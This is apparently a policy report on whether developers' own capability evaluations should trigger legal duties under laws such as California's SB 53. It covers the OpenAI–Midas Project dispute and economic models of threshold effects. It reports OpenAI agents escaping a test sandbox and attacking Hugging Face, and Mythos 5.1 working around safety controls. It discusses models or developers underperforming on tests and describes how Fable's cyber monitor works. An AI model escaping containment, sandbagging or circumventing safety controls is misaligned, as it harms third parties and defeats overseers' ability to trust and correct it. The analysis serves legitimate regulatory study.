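Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had treated as High in cyber capability as a precaution.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over OpenAI's safety framework. The framework calls for special safeguards, separate from the protections against human misuse, to stop models with High cyber capability from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards and had therefore broken a commitment that was now legally binding.

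OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It argued that the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety document published with the model. It had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

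OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

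California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state sued OpenAI in November, but over a different incident from the one in the Midas Project's complaint.

The dispute shows that a company's own threshold can acquire legal force while the company still makes many of the relevant decisions. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the proxy tests and judged the results. To win a case, the state would have to persuade a court that OpenAI had misread its own policy or that the evidence didn't support its finding on autonomy. The second argument would be particularly hard to make without an agreed test.

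The allegation was also possible because OpenAI applied the High label as a precaution, before it had firm evidence. If the company had waited, the Midas Project would have had to dispute that decision before arguing that safeguards were missing. OpenAI could also have amended its framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described the law's minimum standard as requiring a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it, and change it as needed, but not violate it.

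A disagreement in July raised the opposite problem, in which a developer has not yet made a determination that outsiders consider obvious. After OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that an internally deployed model seemed to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability. The Midas Project's founder agreed, based on "a plain reading" of the framework. OpenAI first placed a model at Critical more than five weeks later, when it announced its determination for GPT-6 Astra on September 1.

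A regulator could argue that the safeguards were due as soon as the model met the framework's written description of Critical capability. OpenAI could reasonably argue that they were due only after it had formally determined that the model met that description, because SB 53 makes companies follow their frameworks and OpenAI's framework leaves the final decision to its leadership. A court might still reject OpenAI's argument if the company had delayed its decision without good reason.

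### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

California's November lawsuit concerns the July attack in which OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

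IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that one of the state's two claims uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other alleges a public nuisance. The state brought neither claim under SB 53. Companies' safety commitments may therefore have legal consequences under general business law, even if no AI statute makes them binding. Such claims could also reach a developer too small for SB 53's framework requirement.

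According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026), SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, because the law's reporting duty covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. An evaluation could thus produce strong evidence of a model's cyber capability, and harm another company, without triggering a duty to report.

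The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. But it also wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost much more. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). It said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit became public.

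The case could also discourage thorough capability testing. OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure its models' hacking ability accurately. The complaint criticises OpenAI for removing protections while testing models it knew to be dangerous. A developer could respond to this criticism by building a more secure test environment or by testing less thoroughly. Courts and regulators will need to make clear that they want the more secure environment.

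### Proposed changes

California is considering stricter rules. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. They create a registration system for auditors and a voluntary, government-approved category of independent verification organisations (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, 2026). Neither law requires developers to get an audit, though an audit may help limit their liability. A later executive order sped up parts of the plan and raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside AI companies.

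On November 18, California published recommendations for new legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). OpenAI has asked for a narrower change, an amendment to SB 53. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Engadget, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation to detect conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls. Under that amendment, a model's behaviour during a test could matter legally regardless of its score.

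The recent proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI would go further than any of the laws above, because a model's risk or capability would itself trigger the main restriction.

The table ranks the current arrangements by how directly a developer's evaluation result creates a duty. The Code of Practice comes first because it states what a signatory must do when the result is unacceptable. The three states rank equally below it because the consequence there depends on what the developer has written in its framework.

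| Arrangement | What triggers the duty | Who evaluates | Whose threshold counts | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Provider finds that the risk is, or may soon become, unacceptable | Provider | Provider's own risk tiers, with safety margins | AI Act fines if the provider also breaches the Act |
| California, SB 53 | A result to which the developer's framework attaches safeguards | Developer | Developer's | $1 million per violation |
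| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | Developer | Developer's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 (framework duties from 2028) | As in California | Developer, with a yearly independent audit of compliance | Developer's | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU designation of a model | Commission decision, with capability evaluations among the criteria | Commission assesses the evidence | Capabilities or impact equivalent to models above the compute threshold | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
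| EU compute presumption | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Nobody needs to evaluate capability first | The AI Act's | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

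## Arguments for using one score for both purposes

A legislature might go further than current laws and make a developer's score the trigger for a legal duty. There are four main reasons to do so. Capability scores track danger more closely than training compute does, and the developer has already paid for the test. Using a single score also avoids contradictory conclusions about the same model. Finally, companies can try out thresholds before they become law.

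The researchers behind these arguments mostly wrote in 2024, before any of the state laws existed, and few of them had a shared score in mind. Heim and Koessler were defending compute thresholds. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, discussed how detailed AI regulation should be. Holden Karnofsky comes closest in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), because he hopes that governments will eventually enforce thresholds that companies first adopt voluntarily. Some of these arguments therefore support only part of the case. (A further claim, that a company's own reliance on a score keeps it honest, rests mainly on experience with banks.)

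### Capability scores and training compute

Heim and Koessler describe the link between compute and risk as a chain of three correlations. More training compute tends to reduce a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. All three correlations are imperfect, so compute is a very crude proxy for risk. A capability evaluation depends only on the third correlation.

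A good test of a finished model would capture the full effect of improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning the model or giving it tools. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but a fivefold gain would make it about as capable as a model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵. The EU includes fine-tuning when it counts training compute, but when Heim and Koessler wrote, fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total.

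Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes a similar case against relying on compute, though Cohere is an AI developer and so has an interest in the outcome. The paper points out that better data and model designs can also raise capability without more compute, and that Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has over 20 times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). This example is weaker than it looks, because compute also depends on the amount of training data, and a small model trained on a lot of data can use as much compute as a larger one. Cohere's other objection, that capability is not the same as risk, applies to capability triggers too.

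Heim and Koessler compare the two measures on six points.

| | Training compute | Capability evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Link to risk | Loose | Closer, but omits the number of attackers and the state of society's defences |
| Measurement | Simple and cheap | Difficult and expensive; small changes in prompts can change the result |
| Circumvention | Hard, because using less compute generally makes a model weaker | Easier, because a developer can choose favourable tests or underperform on purpose |
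| Timing | Developers can estimate it before training | Available only during or after training |
| Outside checks | Cloud providers can verify it without seeing the model's design | Checkers need expertise and more information, and may have to repeat the tests |
| Link to the developer's resources | Close: about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, at 2024 prices | Close, because capability comes largely from compute |

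Capability evaluations do better on only one of the six points, but it is the most important one because the law's purpose is to reduce risk. Heim and Koessler would use both measures because a crude one should trigger only cheap, provisional duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model, while a more precise one can trigger expensive duties. A developer that had taken precautions because of its model's compute could drop them if tests showed they were unnecessary.

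This division is sensible, but it attaches the heaviest duties to the measure that developers can manipulate most easily. A company that cuts its training compute to avoid a duty generally gets a worse model, but Heim and Koessler note that a company might be able to lower its score on a particular benchmark without much effect on what the model can do. If enough companies did this, the score would lose some of the close connection to risk that was the reason for using it.

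Capability scores also arrive too late for some purposes. A government that wants developers to protect a model from theft during training needs a trigger that applies before training starts.

The cost to small developers is a more practical objection. If capability were the only trigger, every developer would have to test every new model to find out whether the law applied. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after Newsom's veto of SB 1047, called such a requirement "a death knell for many startups" and predicted thousands of pointless evaluations. Like Heim and Koessler, it proposed using compute to decide which models developers must test. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, also favours compute as an initial filter, partly because it spares small companies, universities and individual researchers.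 A revenue limit like the one in the state laws would also help small developers.

The compute filter will miss some dangerous models, and probably more over time, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Regulators can lower the threshold to keep up, but they will then catch more start-ups and academics. Specialised biological tools are already a problem, since they take roughly a hundredth of the compute needed to train general-purpose models. Transformer suggests also covering models that match the capabilities of those above the threshold, but admits that this is "a bit of a fudge". This approach also brings back the question of who must test.

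The burden of testing on small developers is a good reason to limit capability triggers to models that a less burdensome measure has already selected. Within that group, the largest developers already run the tests. But a government could get the same advantage of measuring capability rather than compute by running its own tests, so the case for using the developer's score needs a further argument.

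### The cost of a second evaluation

The developer already has the model, the staff and the results, and a second evaluation would take more time and money. Schuett and colleagues argue that most of the relevant expertise is inside AI companies, which pay much higher salaries than other research institutions and can give researchers unrestricted access to models. They think the companies' advantage is especially large in elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability. The best techniques vary from one model to another, and the developer's staff know which ones work on theirs. A government team could therefore spend more than the developer and still get a lower score.

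Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what a second evaluation would cost, but the cost depends on the test. Rerunning an automated set of questions is cheap. Karnofsky describes a much more expensive study, in which participants use a harmless pathogen to carry out laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps in making a biological weapon. The organisers have to find and equip participants, then wait while they work.

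Some of these costs would not recur with every model. Karnofsky also describes experiments in which a human expert plays a future AI model and advises participants by chat. Researchers can then turn the conversations into quick automated tests. A public body could pay for this work once and use the tests on every developer's models. A shared score would save the most on laboratory studies of how much a particular model helps people, because researchers would have to repeat those for each model.

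The delay from a second evaluation depends on when it starts. On September 1, 25 days after its first warning, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at Critical. If a regulator had then begun its own 25-day evaluation, it would have finished on September 26, more than three weeks after the actual release. If the regulator had started on August 7, alongside OpenAI, the extra delay might have been close to zero, but OpenAI's engineers would have had to support two teams of testers.

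A bigger problem with the argument is that a developer who knows which tools and prompts raise a score the most also knows which ones to leave out to get a low score. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest. They would let companies decide how to meet broad safety principles, but only under close supervision, with independent third parties testing the models for dangerous capabilities. They suggest that some officials might work permanently in developers' offices.

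A government that followed this advice would still pay for much of the second evaluation, but it could save some money. Schuett and colleagues think it is much easier to judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate than to specify them in advance. Officials might therefore read the developer's records, question its staff and repeat only the tests that looked suspicious. A shared score would save the cost of a full separate evaluation minus the cost of that review. For cheap automated tests, the saving could be very small.

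### Three meanings of consistency

If a company and a regulator test the same model separately, they may reach opposite conclusions. The company's staff would then have to explain why they consider the model safe when the government treats it as dangerous, or the reverse. This can't happen if both use the same score and the same threshold.

Consistency is an advantage of using one score, but it can mean at least three things here: agreement between a company's decision and the law, equal treatment of different companies, or a standard that stays stable over time. A shared score guarantees only the first, and it can make the other two harder to achieve.

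Suppose developers A and B have built equally dangerous models. Developer A uses the 100-task cyber test from the earlier example, with a threshold of 60, and its model solves 62. Developer B wrote its own test of 100 harder tasks and set a threshold of 50. Its model solves 44. A law requires any developer whose model reaches the developer's own threshold to notify a regulator and wait for approval.

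Developer A must wait, while developer B can release its model immediately. The law matches each company's own conclusion, but it treats two equally dangerous models differently. Suppose the regulator instead gives both models the same test with a threshold of 55, and both score 58. Both companies must wait, so the law treats them equally. But the result contradicts developer B's own policy, under which the model has not reached the threshold.

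| | Developer A | Developer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on the developer's own test | 62 | 44 |
| Developer's own threshold | 60 | 50 |
| Company's conclusion | Threshold reached | Threshold not reached |
| Duty if the law uses each developer's own score and threshold | Wait for approval | None |
| Score on the common test (threshold 55) | 58 | 58 |
| Duty under the common test | Wait for approval | Wait for approval |

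Developer B may have honestly misjudged how hard its tasks were. But a regulator that saw only the two companies' own results could not detect such a mistake, since a score of 44 on a hard test may indicate as much ability as 62 on an easier one. The regulator would need to compare the tests or run both models on the same one.

The same difficulty arises with the safeguards that a score triggers. In 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper, OpenAI and Anthropic specified which safeguards each capability level required, while Google DeepMind chose them case by case. A law that enforced each company's policy would have given OpenAI and Anthropic fairly definite duties and Google DeepMind much vaguer ones, even if all three had found the same capability in their models.

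A legislature could get agreement and equal treatment by persuading every developer to use the common test and threshold for its own release decisions. The score would still serve both purposes, but the developer would no longer choose how to produce it. But a mistake in the common test would mislead every developer and the regulator at once.

Alternatively, the regulator could set a common limit on risk and let each developer work out the corresponding capability threshold, using the method Koessler and colleagues recommend to companies. Developers A and B could keep their own tests, and their thresholds would at least be meant to reflect the same level of risk. But Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a risk limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates of risk.

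A law that always matches a developer's policy can still be unstable over time. If a law had automatically adopted OpenAI's thresholds, it would have covered nuclear weapons in 2024. It would have stopped covering them in April 2025, when the company dropped that threshold, even though no legislature had voted for the change.

A fixed official test would prevent this, at least until models began to get perfect scores. But the danger posed by a given level of capability changes as attackers and defences change, so regulators would sometimes have good reasons to move the threshold. They would need to make the change openly and apply it to every developer.

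The value of agreement between the company and the law is also debatable. A company decides whether it can release a model with the safeguards it has, while a regulator may only need to know whether the model deserves a closer look, so the two can reasonably use different thresholds. Disagreement can also reveal mistakes. In the example, the contradictory verdicts on developer B's model would give someone a reason to examine its threshold. With a shared score, there would be no contradiction to prompt that check.

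### Trying out thresholds before they become law

Karnofsky proposes if-then commitments, an idea he helped develop in 2023. A company commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delaying the model if they are not ready. His main example is a model that can advise someone on making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If the model's advice would give that person a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, for instance more than 10%, the developer would need to reliably stop users from getting such advice and have enough security to stop terrorists from stealing the model.

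People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree to such a commitment. Someone who expects the capability next year will expect the safeguards next year, while someone who thinks it will never arrive will expect to pay for little more than testing. In the meantime, companies can find out which tests are practical and how long the safeguards take to build. Karnofsky hoped that regulators would eventually turn the commitments that worked into law. A later article, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024), argued that releasing early versions and improving them may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough.

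Schuett and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the regulator's side. They recommend starting with broad principles and moving towards specific rules as good practices emerge and officials gain expertise. Detailed rules written too early may go out of date or encourage companies to tick boxes. They contrast this approach with US nuclear power, where regulators began with concrete rules and later moved towards principles. They would prefer more detailed rules for AI if officials already knew which safety measures worked, people outside the companies could develop new ones equally well, and legal certainty were a priority. In 2024 they thought these conditions did not hold.

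In September 2024, Karnofsky suggested that regulation based on proven commitments might be possible in about two years. SB 53 took effect sooner, in less than a year and a half, and required large developers to follow their own frameworks, whether or not anyone had shown that the commitments in them worked. Within six weeks, OpenAI was defending a clause on safeguards that it admitted was ambiguous. A longer voluntary trial might have exposed the ambiguity before the clause became binding, but it might also have left the public without enforceable protection for another year or two.

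The main weakness of a voluntary trial is that high scores carry no penalty. The trial can show that a test is affordable, that its results are repeatable and that staff understand the threshold, but not what companies will do when a high score means a six-month legal delay. A company that expects its commitments to become law may also write them more vaguely, or set its thresholds higher, than if it expected them to stay voluntary.

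Voluntary commitments can also include exceptions that a law probably would not. Karnofsky suggests that early commitments could let a company stop complying if a competitor without similar commitments was close to building more capable models. OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception. A threshold may look workable during a trial partly because companies know they can use such an exception. Karnofsky also writes that developers "should be regulated more strictly than how they would regulate themselves", though in 2024 he thought it was probably too early for governments to prescribe particular commitments.

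Some critics doubt that anyone would stop when an if-then commitment required it. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among those who recommended such commitments in the journal *Science*. It also includes the objection that these commitments mean racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop. Another post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, imagines that people in 2020 might have called for a pause if AI models behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' goals. It argues that companies should now pause because models have done these things, or nearly done them.

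Nobody had made those commitments in 2020, so nobody broke a promise. But the example suggests that a capability that seems alarming in advance can seem acceptable once it arrives and a company has a model to sell. A legislature could guard against this by writing the threshold into law, which the current state laws don't do, so that a company could not change it alone.

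## Effects on which models are built and released

A developer that expects a high score to bring costly legal duties can respond before testing by building a less capable model. It can also build the model it wanted but restrict who may use it or for what. A small economic example, created for this report, shows when building a less capable model is more profitable. Its numbers do not describe any real company.

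### The decision to stop below a threshold

Suppose a developer chooses how much cyber capability, s, to build into its next model, measured in points on the 100-task test from the earlier example. Customers pay more for a more capable model, so the developer's revenue is θs, where θ reflects how much they value capability. Building the model costs s²/2, so each extra point costs more than the last. The developer's profit is θs − s²/2.

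These earnings are highest when s equals θ, so θ is the capability the developer prefers. A developer with θ = 70, for example, would build a model that scores 70.

Suppose a law imposes a fixed cost, K, on every model that reaches a threshold, τ. The developer can build the model it prefers and pay K, or stop just below τ and pay nothing. Stopping reduces its earnings from θ²/2 to about θτ − τ²/2, a loss of (θ − τ)²/2. The developer stops if that loss is less than K.

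If the threshold τ is 60 and the cost K of reaching it is 200, a developer that prefers a score of 70 stops just under 60, because it loses only (70 − 60)²/2 = 50 by doing so. A developer that prefers 90 would lose 450 by stopping, so it builds the model it prefers and accepts the cost. A developer that prefers 80 would lose 200 either way. Developers that prefer scores between 60 and 80 therefore stop just under 60, and nobody builds a model that scores in that range.

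The result is all or nothing because the full cost applies at the threshold. A developer that prefers a score of 79 gives up 19 points, while one that prefers 81 gives up none. Duties that grew with capability would make this difference less abrupt. The affected range runs from τ to τ + √(2K), so quadrupling the cost doubles its width.

In the economic model, the developer knows its score in advance and can stop exactly where it likes. In practice, a developer learns the score only after building a version of the AI model, by which time it has spent much of the money. If a finished AI model scores 70 and the developer cuts it back to 60, it loses 700 in revenue (10 points at 70 each) and recovers none of the building cost, so it would rather pay the 200. Under these assumptions, cutting back a finished AI model is worthwhile only if it scores between 60 and about 63.

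A capability trigger will affect what companies build mainly if they can predict scores before or during training. A company that predicts them badly might aim well below the threshold of 60 to be safe, or build what it wants and risk triggering the legal requirements.

Competition could also make stopping less attractive. A developer that stops at 60 while a rival sells a model that scores 75 may lose customers as well as capability. This matters less if the same law covers the rival.

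### What the law adds to a company's own safeguards

A company that follows a safety framework already faces a jump in cost when a model reaches the company's own threshold. Suppose the safeguards required there cost 50 and a law adds another duty at the same threshold on the same score.

| Cost of the company's own safeguards | Cost added by the law | Total cost of crossing 60 | Preferred capabilities at which the developer stops short |
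| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 60 to 80 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 60 to 70 |
| 50 | 22 | 72 | 60 to 72 |
| 50 | 150 | 200 | 60 to 80 |

A duty that costs 22 might be a report to the regulator and an outside check of safeguards the company already planned to use. It widens the affected range by only 2 points. A duty that costs 150 might require a second set of safeguards or a wait for approval, and widens the range by 10 points. A law that only confirms existing safeguards therefore distorts the choice of capability very little, even though it uses the company's own score.

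The same duty of 22 would have a larger effect on a company with no safeguards of its own, because it would create an affected range from 60 to about 67 where there had been none. The calculation also assumes that companies keep their promises. If a company would have abandoned its safeguards as soon as a valuable model crossed the threshold, a law enforcing those safeguards adds the full 72.

If the law instead set its own threshold at 75 on the same scale, the company's safeguards would still cost 50 at a score of 60, and the law would add its 150 at 75. A developer whose preferred score is between 60 and 70 would then stop below 60, and one whose preferred score is between 75 and about 92 would stop below 75. The two thresholds would affect a range of about 27 points, compared with 20 for the shared threshold, but affected developers would give up less capability on average. If developers'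 preferences are spread evenly along the scale, the total capability they give up is the same in both cases. In this model, the total cost of the duties matters more than whether the company and the law share a threshold.

### When stopping short is a good result

A developer that prefers a score of 75 gains 112.5 by going from 60 to 75, before paying for safeguards. If its own safeguards cost 50, it builds the model for a net gain of 62.5. If the law then adds 150 to that cost, the total of 200 exceeds the gain, so the developer keeps the model's score below 60.

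Whether the public should welcome that depends on how much harm the model would have caused despite the company's safeguards. If the expected harm to other people was 100, it exceeded the developer's gain, and the law is meant to prevent such models. If the expected harm was 20, society loses a net benefit of 42.5, plus any benefit to customers beyond the price they would have paid. The loss is especially wasteful if the extra 150 would only have paid for a delay while officials repeated reliable tests.

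Regulators can't observe these values directly, and for cyber capability it is hard even to say which abilities are harmful, because defenders and attackers both look for flaws in software. Anthropic distinguishes between searching for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, and in compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's technique. Claude Fable 5.1 allows the first and blocks the second, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

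A single score out of 100 can hide this distinction. If the hypothetical test mixed both kinds of task, a developer could get below 60 by making its model worse at the work defenders need. The model would then escape the legal duty while keeping most of its value to attackers. (A developer could also lower the score without lowering the capability at all, which is a problem for the honesty of the test.)

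### Removing one capability

Ideally, a developer would remove the dangerous ability and keep everything else. Anthropic has confirmed that it tried to do this with Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. During training, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities.

Opus 4.7 improved in other areas. For example, The Decoder reported that it scored 80.6% on OfficeQA Pro, a test of reasoning about documents, up from 57.1% for Opus 4.6. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged its cyber ability similar to its predecessor's. A successful attempt to reduce cyber ability might produce this pattern. But Anthropic's announcement gave no figure for the reduction, and outsiders can't compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the experiment, so they can't confirm that the attempt worked.

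Anthropic also intentionally avoided training Claude Opus 5 on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8, according to a passage from the company that the software developer Simon Willison quoted. Opus 5 became substantially better at them anyway, because it was more capable in general. SecurityWeek reported that Opus 5 was nearly as good at finding flaws as Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, but well behind it at turning them into working attacks.

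The system card for Fable 5.1 gives results on two tests for Opus 5, Mythos 5 and a newer model, Mythos 5.1. In one test, the model has to find and exploit a flaw in open-source software. In the other, it receives known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine and has to produce a working attack, without some of the browser's usual protections in place.

| | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
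| Open-source software: share of trials in which the model found a flaw | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Open-source software: number of top scores for exploitation | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox: working attacks in 250 trials | 131 | 221 | 245 |

The three models are almost equal at finding flaws but differ widely at exploiting them. This suggests that finding flaws comes with general programming skill, while exploiting them may depend more on specific training. The evidence is weak because Opus 5 is also a cheaper model than Anthropic's top tier, so some of the gap may reflect overall ability. Opus 5 also produced a working Firefox attack in more than half of its trials, so leaving out cyber training did not make it harmless.

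If the pattern holds, the wording of a capability threshold will greatly affect what developers give up to stay below it. They might stay below a threshold for exploiting flaws by leaving out one kind of training, with little effect on other customers. A threshold for finding flaws might force them to build a model that is worse at programming.

Holding back a model's capabilities in one area also doesn't limit its capabilities in others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that the model scored 10.2 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 on an internal organic chemistry test, and chemical weapons are another danger for which developers set thresholds.

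Willison hoped that Opus 5's lack of cyber training would keep the US government from shutting it down. A legal capability trigger would give developers a similar motive to leave dangerous training out, though his remark is not evidence of Anthropic's motives. Such a law might make companies much more willing to omit this training, which would be a real gain if it reduced the models' dangerous abilities as well as their scores.

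### Limiting who can use a model

Developers can also build a model with a dangerous capability and restrict access to it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of safety concerns. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that only a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies received it.

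Anthropic planned to test new cyber safeguards on less capable models, starting with Opus 4.7, before eventually releasing Mythos-class models widely. The limited release gave defenders early access and the company time to build protections. It also left Anthropic to decide who counted as a defender. A small software company with a serious security problem might need the model as much as a large one but have no way to get it.

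By June, Anthropic had found a way to release a powerful new model more widely. It offered the model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the system card (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic did the same with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1. The two are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it has vetted. At launch, vetted users in the life sciences could get looser biology safeguards, and looser cyber safeguards were due to follow. Business customers without direct access to Mythos 5.1 can still benefit from it through an Anthropic product that scans their software for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review.

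Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A monitoring tool reads the model's internal activity and flags any conversation that seems to concern cybersecurity. A second AI model then helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most of Anthropic's services, the older Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the safeguards catch. The safeguards caught the tasks in every cyber capability test Anthropic tried, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on those tests.

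A law with a capability trigger would have to specify which of these forms to test. If it required testing the product that ordinary customers use, Fable 5.1 would score about as well as Opus 4.8 and might fall below a threshold that Mythos 5.1 exceeded. If it required testing the model without safeguards, both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would exceed the threshold. Anthropic runs its cyber capability tests with the safeguards off because it considers the underlying model most relevant to risk. That seems right, since a user might defeat the safeguards (Anthropic calls this extremely difficult but not impossible) and someone who stole the model wouldn't face them.

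The law could still let developers meet the duty by selling a restricted version of the model. In the illustration, suppose crossing the threshold costs 200 for an unrestricted release but only 98 for a restricted one, including lost sales. A developer that goes past 60 will choose the cheaper option, so developers now stop short only if they would prefer a score between 60 and 74, rather than between 60 and 80. The developer that prefers 75 now builds its model. A cheap and effective way to restrict access therefore protects the public and also allows useful models to be built that the law would otherwise have discouraged.

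CyberScoop quoted Anthropic as admitting that Fable 5's safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and sometimes blocked harmless requests. Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Opus 5 does. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it has greater cyber capability.

OpenAI also restricted GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions, but only after placing the model at Critical, the company's highest cyber level. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber tiers. That tier covers models that give meaningful help with known methods of attack but still need people to run large operations. Anthropic added the extra safeguards anyway, because the test results were strong and the model was approaching the upper tier, which covers fully autonomous operations with new kinds of attack.

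A law that relied on the determination alone might have made Anthropic less cautious. If extra safeguards counted as an admission that the model belonged in the upper tier, the company would have had a reason not to add them.

All these decisions followed company policy, so they don't measure the effect of a law. Anthropic's cyber tiers come from a framework that it also uses to comply with Californian and EU rules, but no legal duty applied automatically when its models reached a particular cyber score. The releases show that developers can build a capability without giving every user access to it, which has some disadvantages for users, but not which option a developer would choose if a high score triggered burdensome legal requirements.

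### Delay, internal use and leaving a market

Delay can cost a developer far more than the fixed sum in the illustration. Suppose the developer that prefers 80 expects to sell its model for 18 months before a better one replaces it, for total revenue of 80 × 80 = 6,400. If sales are spread evenly and the delay doesn't postpone the model's replacement, each month of delay would cost about 356. Stopping just below 60 would cost only 200. A six-month wait for approval would cost more than 2,100, but even a one-month wait could lead the developer to build a weaker model.

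These figures probably overstate the effect on a company whose customers will wait, or whose regulator can work while the company prepares the release. But they suggest that a legislature should worry more about how long a requirement takes to meet than about what the paperwork costs.

If the duty applies only when a model goes on sale, the developer can avoid the delay by keeping the model for its own staff. It gives up sales but may still gain a great deal, because its staff can use the model to help build later ones. Technical staff surveyed by Anthropic estimated, on average, that Mythos Preview increased their productivity about fourfold compared with using no AI. The company estimated that overall progress had less than doubled, and outside testers suspected that the staff's estimates were too high. Even a much smaller gain could make a model worth keeping inside the company.

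Restricting a model to internal use protects the public from malicious customers but not from the model's own behaviour. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety controls to finish a task in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. California already requires summaries of companies' assessments of the risks from internal use, but a law that reserved its stronger safeguards for public release would encourage companies to keep their most capable models internal, where outsiders know least about them.

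A developer can also withhold a model from a market that regulates it. A market that provides 10% of revenue is worth 640 to the developer that prefers 80, so that developer would rather pay 200 than leave. It would leave only if the market provided less than about 3% of revenue. Large markets can therefore impose heavier duties than small ones before developers leave. A developer might also delay release in one market while selling the model in others, which would deprive local users of the model without doing much to protect them from attackers abroad.

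### Two economic models of safety rules

The responses described so far each involve a single company. Two published economic models examine how a safety rule for one company affects the work of another. Both deal with minimum safety levels and include no capability threshold, and neither uses data from an actual regulation.

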